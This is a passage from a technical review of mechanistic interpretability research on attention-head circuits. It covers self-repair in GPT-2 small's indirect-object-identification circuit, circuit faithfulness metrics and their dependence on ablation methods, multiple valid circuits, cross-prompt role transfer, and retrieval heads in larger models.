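Ten heads in the known circuit are in later layers and so can respond. Seven fitted the line, all with a negative γ. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was L11H2, at −0.13. L10H1 and L10H6, both on the list of backups, showed no measurable response. L11H10, the other negative head besides L10H7, followed a curve that became a straight line when the researchers also controlled L10H7.

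The results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the seven heads. They are weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because the extra doses used to check the line fell between the doses used to fit it. Which heads respond is also uncertain, because all ten passed when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for the normal run.

Patrawala and colleagues' results partly agree. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion. But when they removed the output completely, the next layer often not only stopped opposing it but also wrote in the same direction, replacing some of what was lost. This was especially common early in the model.

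### When two measures disagree

In this invented example, head A contributes 2 logits to the right answer. The table shows each component's direct contribution before and after A is removed.

| Component | Normal run | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, a backup | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Head N, a negative head | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Added by rescaling | – | 0.3 |
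| **Logit of the right answer** | **12.0** | **11.5** |

Removing head A, which directly contributes 2.0 logits, lowers the logit by only 0.5. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution, which here is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Head C directly contributes 0.7 logits, and if nothing compensates for it, removing it lowers the logit by 0.7. A is therefore nearly three times as important as C by direct contribution, but less important by ablation. A researcher who kept only heads worth at least 1 logit would keep A if they measured direct contribution and discard it if they used ablation.

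Both measures are correct. The direct contribution measures what A did in the normal run, while ablation measures how well the model performs without A. A head can therefore contribute a lot in the normal run without being necessary, so a small drop in performance after ablation doesn't show that the head is irrelevant.

B is even easier to miss, since its direct contribution and the loss from removing it are both only 0.2. Removing A and B together causes a loss of 1.3, assuming nothing else changes, whereas their separate losses add up to 0.7. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-2 small. On its IOI prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

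Rushing and Nanda think the danger to circuit research is limited. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

### Measurements that allow for self-repair

One remedy is to stop later components from reacting. In the example, removing A while holding B, N and the normalisation at their normal values causes the full 2-logit drop. Path patching to the logits prevents repair by other heads but still allows repair by MLPs and layer normalisation. However, freezing all later components also hides any useful work they do with A's output.

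The replacement value also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most. Mean ablation is safer but uneven. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, it put L9H6 outside the range between its two natural values on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others, which can make heads in the IOI circuit look more important than they are or hide them. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched values, which is a reason to use closely matched prompts.

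Researchers have to remove the main heads first to find their backups. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely inactive backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the normal model and once without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting something specific to the name movers.

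The 94% is partly expected, because Wang and colleagues had originally picked the backups by their effect after the same removal. In a further test that didn't depend on those labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads chosen by their method at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, so those heads were doing much of the repair. The method needs a known set of main heads to remove, so it can extend a circuit that researchers have already found but can't discover one from scratch.

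## Testing whether a set of heads explains the behaviour

Backup heads make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If GPT-2 small can do the IOI task without its name movers, a circuit that omits the backups may reproduce the behaviour and still misdescribe the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore tested its circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### The three criteria

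Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues calculated F(C) by replacing the output of every head outside C with its average over the reference prompts. C \ K is the circuit with a further set of heads, K, removed in the same way.

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the two should still match after losing the same heads, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
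- Minimality: every head v in the circuit should matter, so for each v there should be some subset K of the other heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues explain why faithfulness is not enough, using the example of a model that runs two identical mechanisms, A and B, and joins their results with OR. Suppose that the logit difference is 4 if at least one mechanism is intact and 0 otherwise, and that losing any one head breaks its mechanism.

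| Test | Circuit has A only | Circuit has A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: circuit against model | 4 and 4, gap 0 | 4 and 4, gap 0 |
| Completeness: remove A from both | 0 and 4, gap 4 | 4 and 4, gap 0 |
| Minimality: remove one head of A | 4 to 0, change 4 | 4 to 4, change 0 |
| Minimality: remove B, then one head of A | – | 4 to 0, change 4 |

A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, although A is only half of what the model uses. Removing A from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still has B. The last two rows show why the minimality test allows other heads to be absent. When both mechanisms are running, removing any single head changes nothing, so a test that removed one head at a time would reject every head in the complete circuit.

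### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

Completeness is harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each head group in turn, and ten subsets that a greedy search built head by head to maximise the mismatch. The random subsets and whole groups gave small mismatches. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Those subsets usually mixed heads from several groups, so it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

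Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value, even after Wang and colleagues had chosen a favourable set of other heads to remove.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a "naive" circuit with half as many heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It leaves out both the negative heads, which lower the logit difference, and the backups, which can raise it, so its omissions may partly cancel. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large mismatches for both circuits, so the full circuit is the better description only under the other two removal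 tests.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time.

- Removing individual edges, instead of whole heads, raised the score. When they also kept track of token positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. This version is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit.
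- Using values from single reference prompts, instead of averages, tended to lower the score.
- Ignoring the positions at which the heads are supposed to act lowered it.
- Averaging over more reference prompts raised it.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both pairs average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can evidently match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

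Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same on every prompt. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but substituting a value from another prompt preserves the information, so the circuit can omit the edge. ACDC did poorly with resampled values on such models because Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the edges needed under resampling, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

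For the IOI task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that behaviour in place, so the circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the ablation method used.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare search methods on equal terms. Every prompt has a set partner prompt that supplies the replacement values, and the score is

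f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Each search method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark then reports two numbers, the area under the curve of f against circuit size and the area between that curve and 1. They serve different purposes. Leaving out negative heads might push f up to 1.2, which improves the first number, because the circuit performs better, and worsens the second, because the circuit is less like the model.

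On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had an average distance from the model of 0.75. Circuits found by attribution patching on edges were closer, at 0.03 when the method used the partner prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Attribution patching on whole components reached only 0.38, because including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges.

The advantage of partner prompts may be partly due to the benchmark also using them for scoring. *MIB* includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so search results can be compared with the correct circuit. On this model, averages scored slightly higher than partner prompts (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect and random circuits scored 0.44).

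*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a more direct failure of faithfulness as a measure. It compares circuits of equal size, made by editing reference circuits. A circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than another that reproduced more of the model's behaviour on new prompts, and in some cases higher than the reference circuit itself. This happened even when the ablation used values from other prompts.

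### Different circuits can pass the same test

More than one circuit can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that made no errors. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity. These interpretations can describe different algorithms, such as computing XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

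Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is some reason to expect less ambiguity in models that do many things. Méloux and colleagues did not test transformers, so the counts themselves don't apply to language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They used a search method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. To test each circuit, they zeroed all the other edges and counted an answer as correct if the right name scored higher than the repeated one. On the IOI task, the search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both answered every prompt correctly, and they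 shared only 96 edges, roughly twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit, the rest of the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's edges, but it was right only 46% of the time. The two circuits are therefore not independent copies like A and B in the OR example, where removing one leaves the other working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the model's other edges interfere with the second circuit when the first is missing.

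Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit and 20 in every circuit. The 11 edges alone were right more than 90% of the time, so Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for a smaller core and found three edges that were right on 86.7% of prompts. The three edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

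This route is surprising because L10H7 is a negative head that normally attends to "Mary" and works against the right answer. The head probably attends equally to every position here because the three-edge circuit supplies nothing to its queries or keys. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit about twice as much as Mary's. The circuit gets the right answer without name movers or S-inhibition heads, by using L10H7 in a way the intact model does not.

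Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found with the penalty cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. New searches that could not use the three edges found no circuit more than 80% accurate on the usual mixture of prompts, but they succeeded when the repeated name always came first or always came second. However, a circuit can succeed on such prompts by always choosing the name in a fixed position, so this is weak evidence that the model has another way of doing the full task.

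Other search methods also gave unstable results. ACDC found different circuits when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order in which it examined the heads within a layer, and attribution patching found different circuits when they replaced the names in the prompts. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), another 2025 study, by Méloux and colleagues, found that the scores gradient-based attribution gives to edges vary greatly from one input to another.

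A stricter target leaves less room for circuits to differ. With a method called Edge Pruning, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to the fact that a logit is a sum of many contributions. They prove that, under assumptions that make the model approximately linear, different circuits with little overlap can match it equally well. Suppose, for example, that twenty components each add 0.2 to the right answer's lead, and a lead of 1 is enough to pass. Any five of them will then pass, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five. The model uses all twenty components, so each circuit of five is a sample of them.

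### Whether different circuits share one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues in reply that circuits may differ in their edges and still carry out the same computation. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both 2026 papers.) Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to give the target next. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

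In the largest model, circuits varied a great deal even within the same frequency band, and only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. Two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This gap was small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

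Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from, and by 73.3 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words. In another experiment, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

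To check whether these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, compared with 21% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

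This is good evidence that the Pythia circuits share a copying mechanism. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but neither experiment establishes whether the IOI circuits found by Chen, Jin and colleagues share a mechanism. The three-edge circuit, at least, cannot share the one described in 2022, because it contains none of the heads that move the right name to the output. Anyone making this reply also needs a test of when two mechanisms are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes one that doesn't require researchers to interpret either mechanism first, but the test compares whole models, not circuits within one model.

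Testing whole heads can conceal differences between circuits because it keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including many edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that testing the edges common to all five conditions this way raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest increase in the largest model. But for the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues had found higher scores when testing edges than when testing whole heads, so neither test is always more lenient.

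Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network without being the only valid one. But finding a faithful circuit doesn't establish which heads the model uses, because faithfulness shows only that those heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour under one kind of ablation. Path patching and tests of what each head reads and writes in the intact model provide separate evidence.

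Repeating the search also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit on the other conditions. In their four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, but they involved all 25 heads that attended to the answer as induction heads do. At least for copying, the heads with a known role varied much less across conditions than the exact connections between them.

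## Whether a role holds when the prompt changes

Researchers usually identify a head's role using prompts built from a few templates, but give the role a more general name. A duplicate-token head, for example, should detect any repeated token, not only a repeated name in a sentence about giving. If a role is as general as its name, it should predict how the head behaves on prompts that weren't used to identify it.

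### When both names repeat

According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small removes any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. This algorithm gives no answer when both names appear twice, which makes the circuit a good test case.

Wang and colleagues tried such prompts themselves, adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", after the clause that introduces the two names. In the control prompts, the added sentence was about John, so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

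| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| With an extra "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| With an extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra "Mary" hurts performance substantially, as one would expect if the circuit relies on detecting repeats, and the control suggests that the added sentence alone is not the cause. But GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts, even though the algorithm gives no reason to prefer either name. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain this. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The prompts they had used to find the circuit have no second "Mary".

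A 2024 study of IOI prompt variants examined this discrepancy. Its example adds only three words, "Mary was happy", after the opening clause of the usual sentence about Mary and John, and GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence. The study found that the circuit also works on such prompts, using the same heads with some additional connections into them. The test may make it easier for the circuit to succeed, because the circuit includes duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeat, which removes much of the evidence that "Mary" occurred twice. This can't explain the full model's success, because its heads run normally at every position.

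Another test, in August 2026, used prompts with the extra "Mary" in a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Each prompt was paired with one that replaced the extra "Mary" with another word, as in "Cedar Park". Over 128 prompt pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.23. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

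The duplicate-token heads detected the repeated "Mary". They gave 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention from "Mary" in the park's name to the first "Mary", compared with almost none from the neutral word. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two shifted noticeably towards the park's name.

The matched pairs isolate the effect of the repeated name better than the 2022 prompts do, because only one word changes. But they repeat the name in a weaker way, as part of a place name ("Mary Park") rather than as the subject of a sentence ("Mary had a good day"). The tests also used different templates, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their results comes from grammar. The August test recorded attention without patching anything, so it can't establish what the S-inhibition heads respond to.

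The duplicate-token role holds fairly well across these prompt changes, but the stated algorithm fails because detecting a repeated name is not enough to remove it from the candidate answers. The S-inhibition heads evidently treat some repeats differently from others. They may also use cues about who is giving, which would fit Franco and Crovella's finding that a head attending to the verb of giving feeds L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads.

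Newer models hardly have this weakness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested models on 500 prompts with the added clause "Mary was talking on the phone". GPT-2 small was right on 68.4% of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 99.8% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100%.

### Other changes to the wording

Circuits can also differ between prompts that the model does well on. Rai and colleagues made versions of the IOI task with the names in a different order, three people instead of two, a passive verb, or letters in place of names. For each version, they found a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges and tested it on related versions. A circuit transferred to another version if it was about as faithful on that version as the version's own circuit. Of 21 pairs of versions across the three models, 3 transferred in both directions, 14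 in one direction and 4 in neither. In GPT-2 small, no pair transferred in both directions.

A one-way transfer may mean only that one mechanism includes the other, so the four complete failures to transfer are better evidence that the mechanisms differ. A single circuit search can miss such differences. In Llama, a circuit found on an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found separately for addition and boxes scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's.

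*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a similar dependence on templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This may be too pessimistic. The templates in that experiment fell into only two groups, so there could be far fewer mechanisms than ways to phrase a task.

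A head can also keep its role while the inputs that guide it change. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. For each head, they looked for the earlier outputs whose removal would stop it from attending to the chosen word. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first.

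The name mover L9H9 appears in both groups, but different signals direct its attention in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to", where L9H9 forms its query, so L9H9 attends to "Kelly". Because the two names compete for attention, this also reduces attention to "Jack". When the right name is the first item instead, L9H9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

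These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them from examples of text that activated each signal. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical test of fit. The split by name order does not depend on the descriptions, but in Pythia 160M the circuits grouped by smaller differences in wording instead.

Role labels can change even when the task and template stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled the heads in the Pythia models they studied by their attention patterns on the copying task. When they drew new sets of prompts, 77–87% of heads kept the same label.

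The names in a sentence can also matter more than the IOI roles suggest. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on just under 1% of ordinary IOI prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 26-head circuit makes the same mistakes in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other prompts the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name.

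Some of the missing influence came from heads outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position, and on new prompts this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The known groups therefore describe how GPT-2 small usually succeeds, but they leave out too much of the model to predict when it will fail.

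### Four kinds of evidence for a role

These experiments test whether a circuit or an attention pattern reappears on other prompts. A stricter test moves a head's output into another prompt and checks whether it still has the effect expected from the head's role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ranks this test highest in a series of tests that give increasingly strong evidence, and passing one does not guarantee passing the next.

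1. Necessity means that removing the head harms the task. Quirke sets the head's output to zero at every position and measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. As a control, Quirke subtracts the largest fall on any other task, so a head that harms everything doesn't count as specific.
2. Decodability means that a simple classifier can identify the task or operation from the head's output. The control prompts share an answer but require different operations, which helps to show whether the classifier is only detecting similar wording.
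3. Same-prompt repair means that restoring the head's normal output undoes the damage from zeroing it. Quirke restores the output either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, to find out when the model needs the head.
4. Cross-prompt transfer means that the head's output from a source prompt changes what the model does on a target prompt. For example, an output from an addition problem should make the model add when the target asks it to subtract.

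Repair is measured as a fraction:

recovery = (damage from zeroing − damage left after restoring) / damage from zeroing

Transfer needs more controls, because an output can carry many things besides the operation. Quirke uses four:

- In the same-computation control, the source and target ask for the same operation with different wording or context. If the source's answer rises as much as before, the change of operation did not cause the rise.
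- In the same-answer control, they ask for different operations but have the same answer. A similar effect here suggests that the patch carries information about the answer.
- In the same-prompt control, the target receives its own normal output, which should change almost nothing.
- In the matched-random control, the patch is random but equally large, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

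To count as successful, a transfer must outperform the relevant controls and change which answer the model ranks first, not just slightly raise the source answer's probability.

### A head that repairs but does not transfer

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. One of the most promising cases was clock times in Qwen, where zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%.

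One possible interpretation is that L0H0 determines whether the model adds or subtracts. To test this, we can take L0H0's output from a source prompt that asks for the time two hours after 5:00 and move it into a target prompt that asks for the time two hours before 5:00. If the output carries the instruction to add, the model's answer should shift from 3:00 towards 7:00.

On Quirke's prompts, moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But the same-computation control raised it by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Moving the outputs of all five heads raised it by 1.328, compared with 1.600 for the control. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more likely.

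The patch evidently transferred more than the operation. L0H0 is in the first layer, so its output can depend only on the prompt's tokens and their positions. Copying this output across the whole prompt probably brings in much of the source prompt's wording.

The other single heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions also failed to transfer an operation.

| Head | Task | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability |
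|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen L0H0 | Clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama L0H5 | Digit properties | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama L8H11 | Comparison | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama L6H4 | Comparison | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral L25H12 | Dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral L8H1 | Comparison | 0.95 | +0.126 |

For head L8H1 in Mistral, the source prompt's answer gained 0.236 relative to the right answer, but it gained more, 0.279, in a control where both prompts asked for the same comparison.

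Zero ablation may explain some of these results, since it can do harm by removing a vector that a head writes on every prompt. Restoring that vector would repair the harm, but swapping it between prompts would change almost nothing. Llama's L0H5 shows this pattern. Mean ablation would help identify such heads.

Being able to decode the task from the selected heads' outputs is also weak evidence of their role. Classifiers identified the task from these outputs with 76–93% accuracy, but they did at least as well with the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Information about the task seems to be available in many places, whether or not the model uses it there.

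A head that is necessary for one task may have a broader role. Qwen's L23H12 looked like an arithmetic head in the first screen, and restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired all the damage. But in a larger test on Qwen's own answers, removing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and 10% of answers on another task, so it seems to support the answer without being specific to arithmetic.

### What the failed transfers do not show

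Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five tasks. These included every model and task, but each task had only 25 questions with fixed templates. The results are good evidence that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, though they don't show how often this happens.

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke tried it on function vectors, which are summaries of a task that researchers can add to a new prompt. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. This control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but it doesn't show that the method can override an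 existing one, as the tests on single heads required.

A second positive control did involve overriding an instruction, in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract using only the last digit. Quirke trained three models from random starting points. One formed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, and patching this signal raised the rate of successful overrides from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two formed no strong signal, so they could not be used to test the method. This result shows that an override is possible in principle, but it provides little evidence about single heads in a 7-billion-parameter model.

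Quirke also looked for a reusable operation in Qwen on longer problems such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily tell whether the first step was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%. One way, the intervention barely affected the output, so that result is weaker.

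A reusable signal might still exist in the MLPs, in the residual stream at other layers, or across several heads together. Cross-prompt transfer is also the wrong standard for some roles, because a head that maintains something the model needs on every prompt can be important without carrying a signal that transfers between prompts.

Some signals transfer between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues moved the S-inhibition heads' outputs from one IOI prompt to another, which made the other of the two names the more likely prediction. This is strong evidence about what information these heads pass on, although they tested only transfers between closely matched sentences.

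Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a signal that also works across different sentence structures. They studied how Pythia 1B predicts "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They traced most of this behaviour to 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position before the verb. Moving these components' activations between sentence types worked about as well as moving them within one type, except to or from the simplest sentences. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. The head carries the subject's number along a single direction, which describes its output much more precisely than a label such as "time-arithmetic head".

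## Head groups found in larger models

The IOI circuit handles sentences of about fifteen words. Larger models can find a fact in a long document, infer a task from a few examples and solve simple logic problems, and researchers have reported groups of heads for each of these abilities. To find a group, researchers usually score every head, remove the highest-scoring ones and compare the effect with that of removing random heads. The members of a group therefore depend heavily on how the heads are scored.

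### Heads that copy facts from long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that models use in the needle-in-a-haystack test. In this test, researchers hide a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and ask a question that the sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. The score is

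retrieval score = needle tokens the head gets credit for / all tokens in the needle

so a head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 3–6% of heads qualified. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve models by optimising these heads, still defines them by the same score.

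When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model scored below 50% on the test. Disabling random heads did much less harm. When they disabled only the strongest heads, models often gave part of the answer. For example, they mentioned eating a sandwich but not the park to eat it in. With more heads disabled, models invented fluent but false answers. In Mistral 7B, disabling the heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to look back at the question and its own earlier steps, but it hardly affected answers given without written reasoning.

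### Heads that retrieve across languages

A copying score misses heads that help a model read a fact in one language and state it in another. To find such heads, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, put the needle in English and asked for the answer in another language. If a head attends mostly to "evening" while the model writes the German word "abends", the head earns no credit under the copying score but does under their retrieval-transition score. A second language model determines which tokens correspond. Only 67% of its links were correct by a human annotator's standard, but using another model led to nearly the same top heads.

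In Qwen2.5-7B, the 25 highest-scoring retrieval heads and the 25 highest-scoring retrieval-transition heads for each language had eight to ten heads in common. Patel and colleagues disabled 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on mathematical word problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The table gives average accuracy.

| Heads disabled | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
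| None | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| 25 random heads | 23.3% | 52.0% |
| 25 retrieval heads | 19.7% | 38.9% |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 7.7% | 6.7% |

The retrieval-transition heads clearly matter, but their role may not be to move between languages. Each problem was in the same language as its answer, and without these heads Llama's accuracy on the English problems fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues think that the heads link a language-independent stage of processing to the output language. The models might also need them to write coherently in general. On German exam questions that Qwen got wrong after losing either group, its answers were incoherent in 64% of cases without the retrieval-transition heads and 13% without the retrieval heads.

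Patel and colleagues' method of disabling heads adds to the uncertainty. They describe giving every position the same very low attention score. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so a head disabled this way would still output an average of the values from every position it can attend to.

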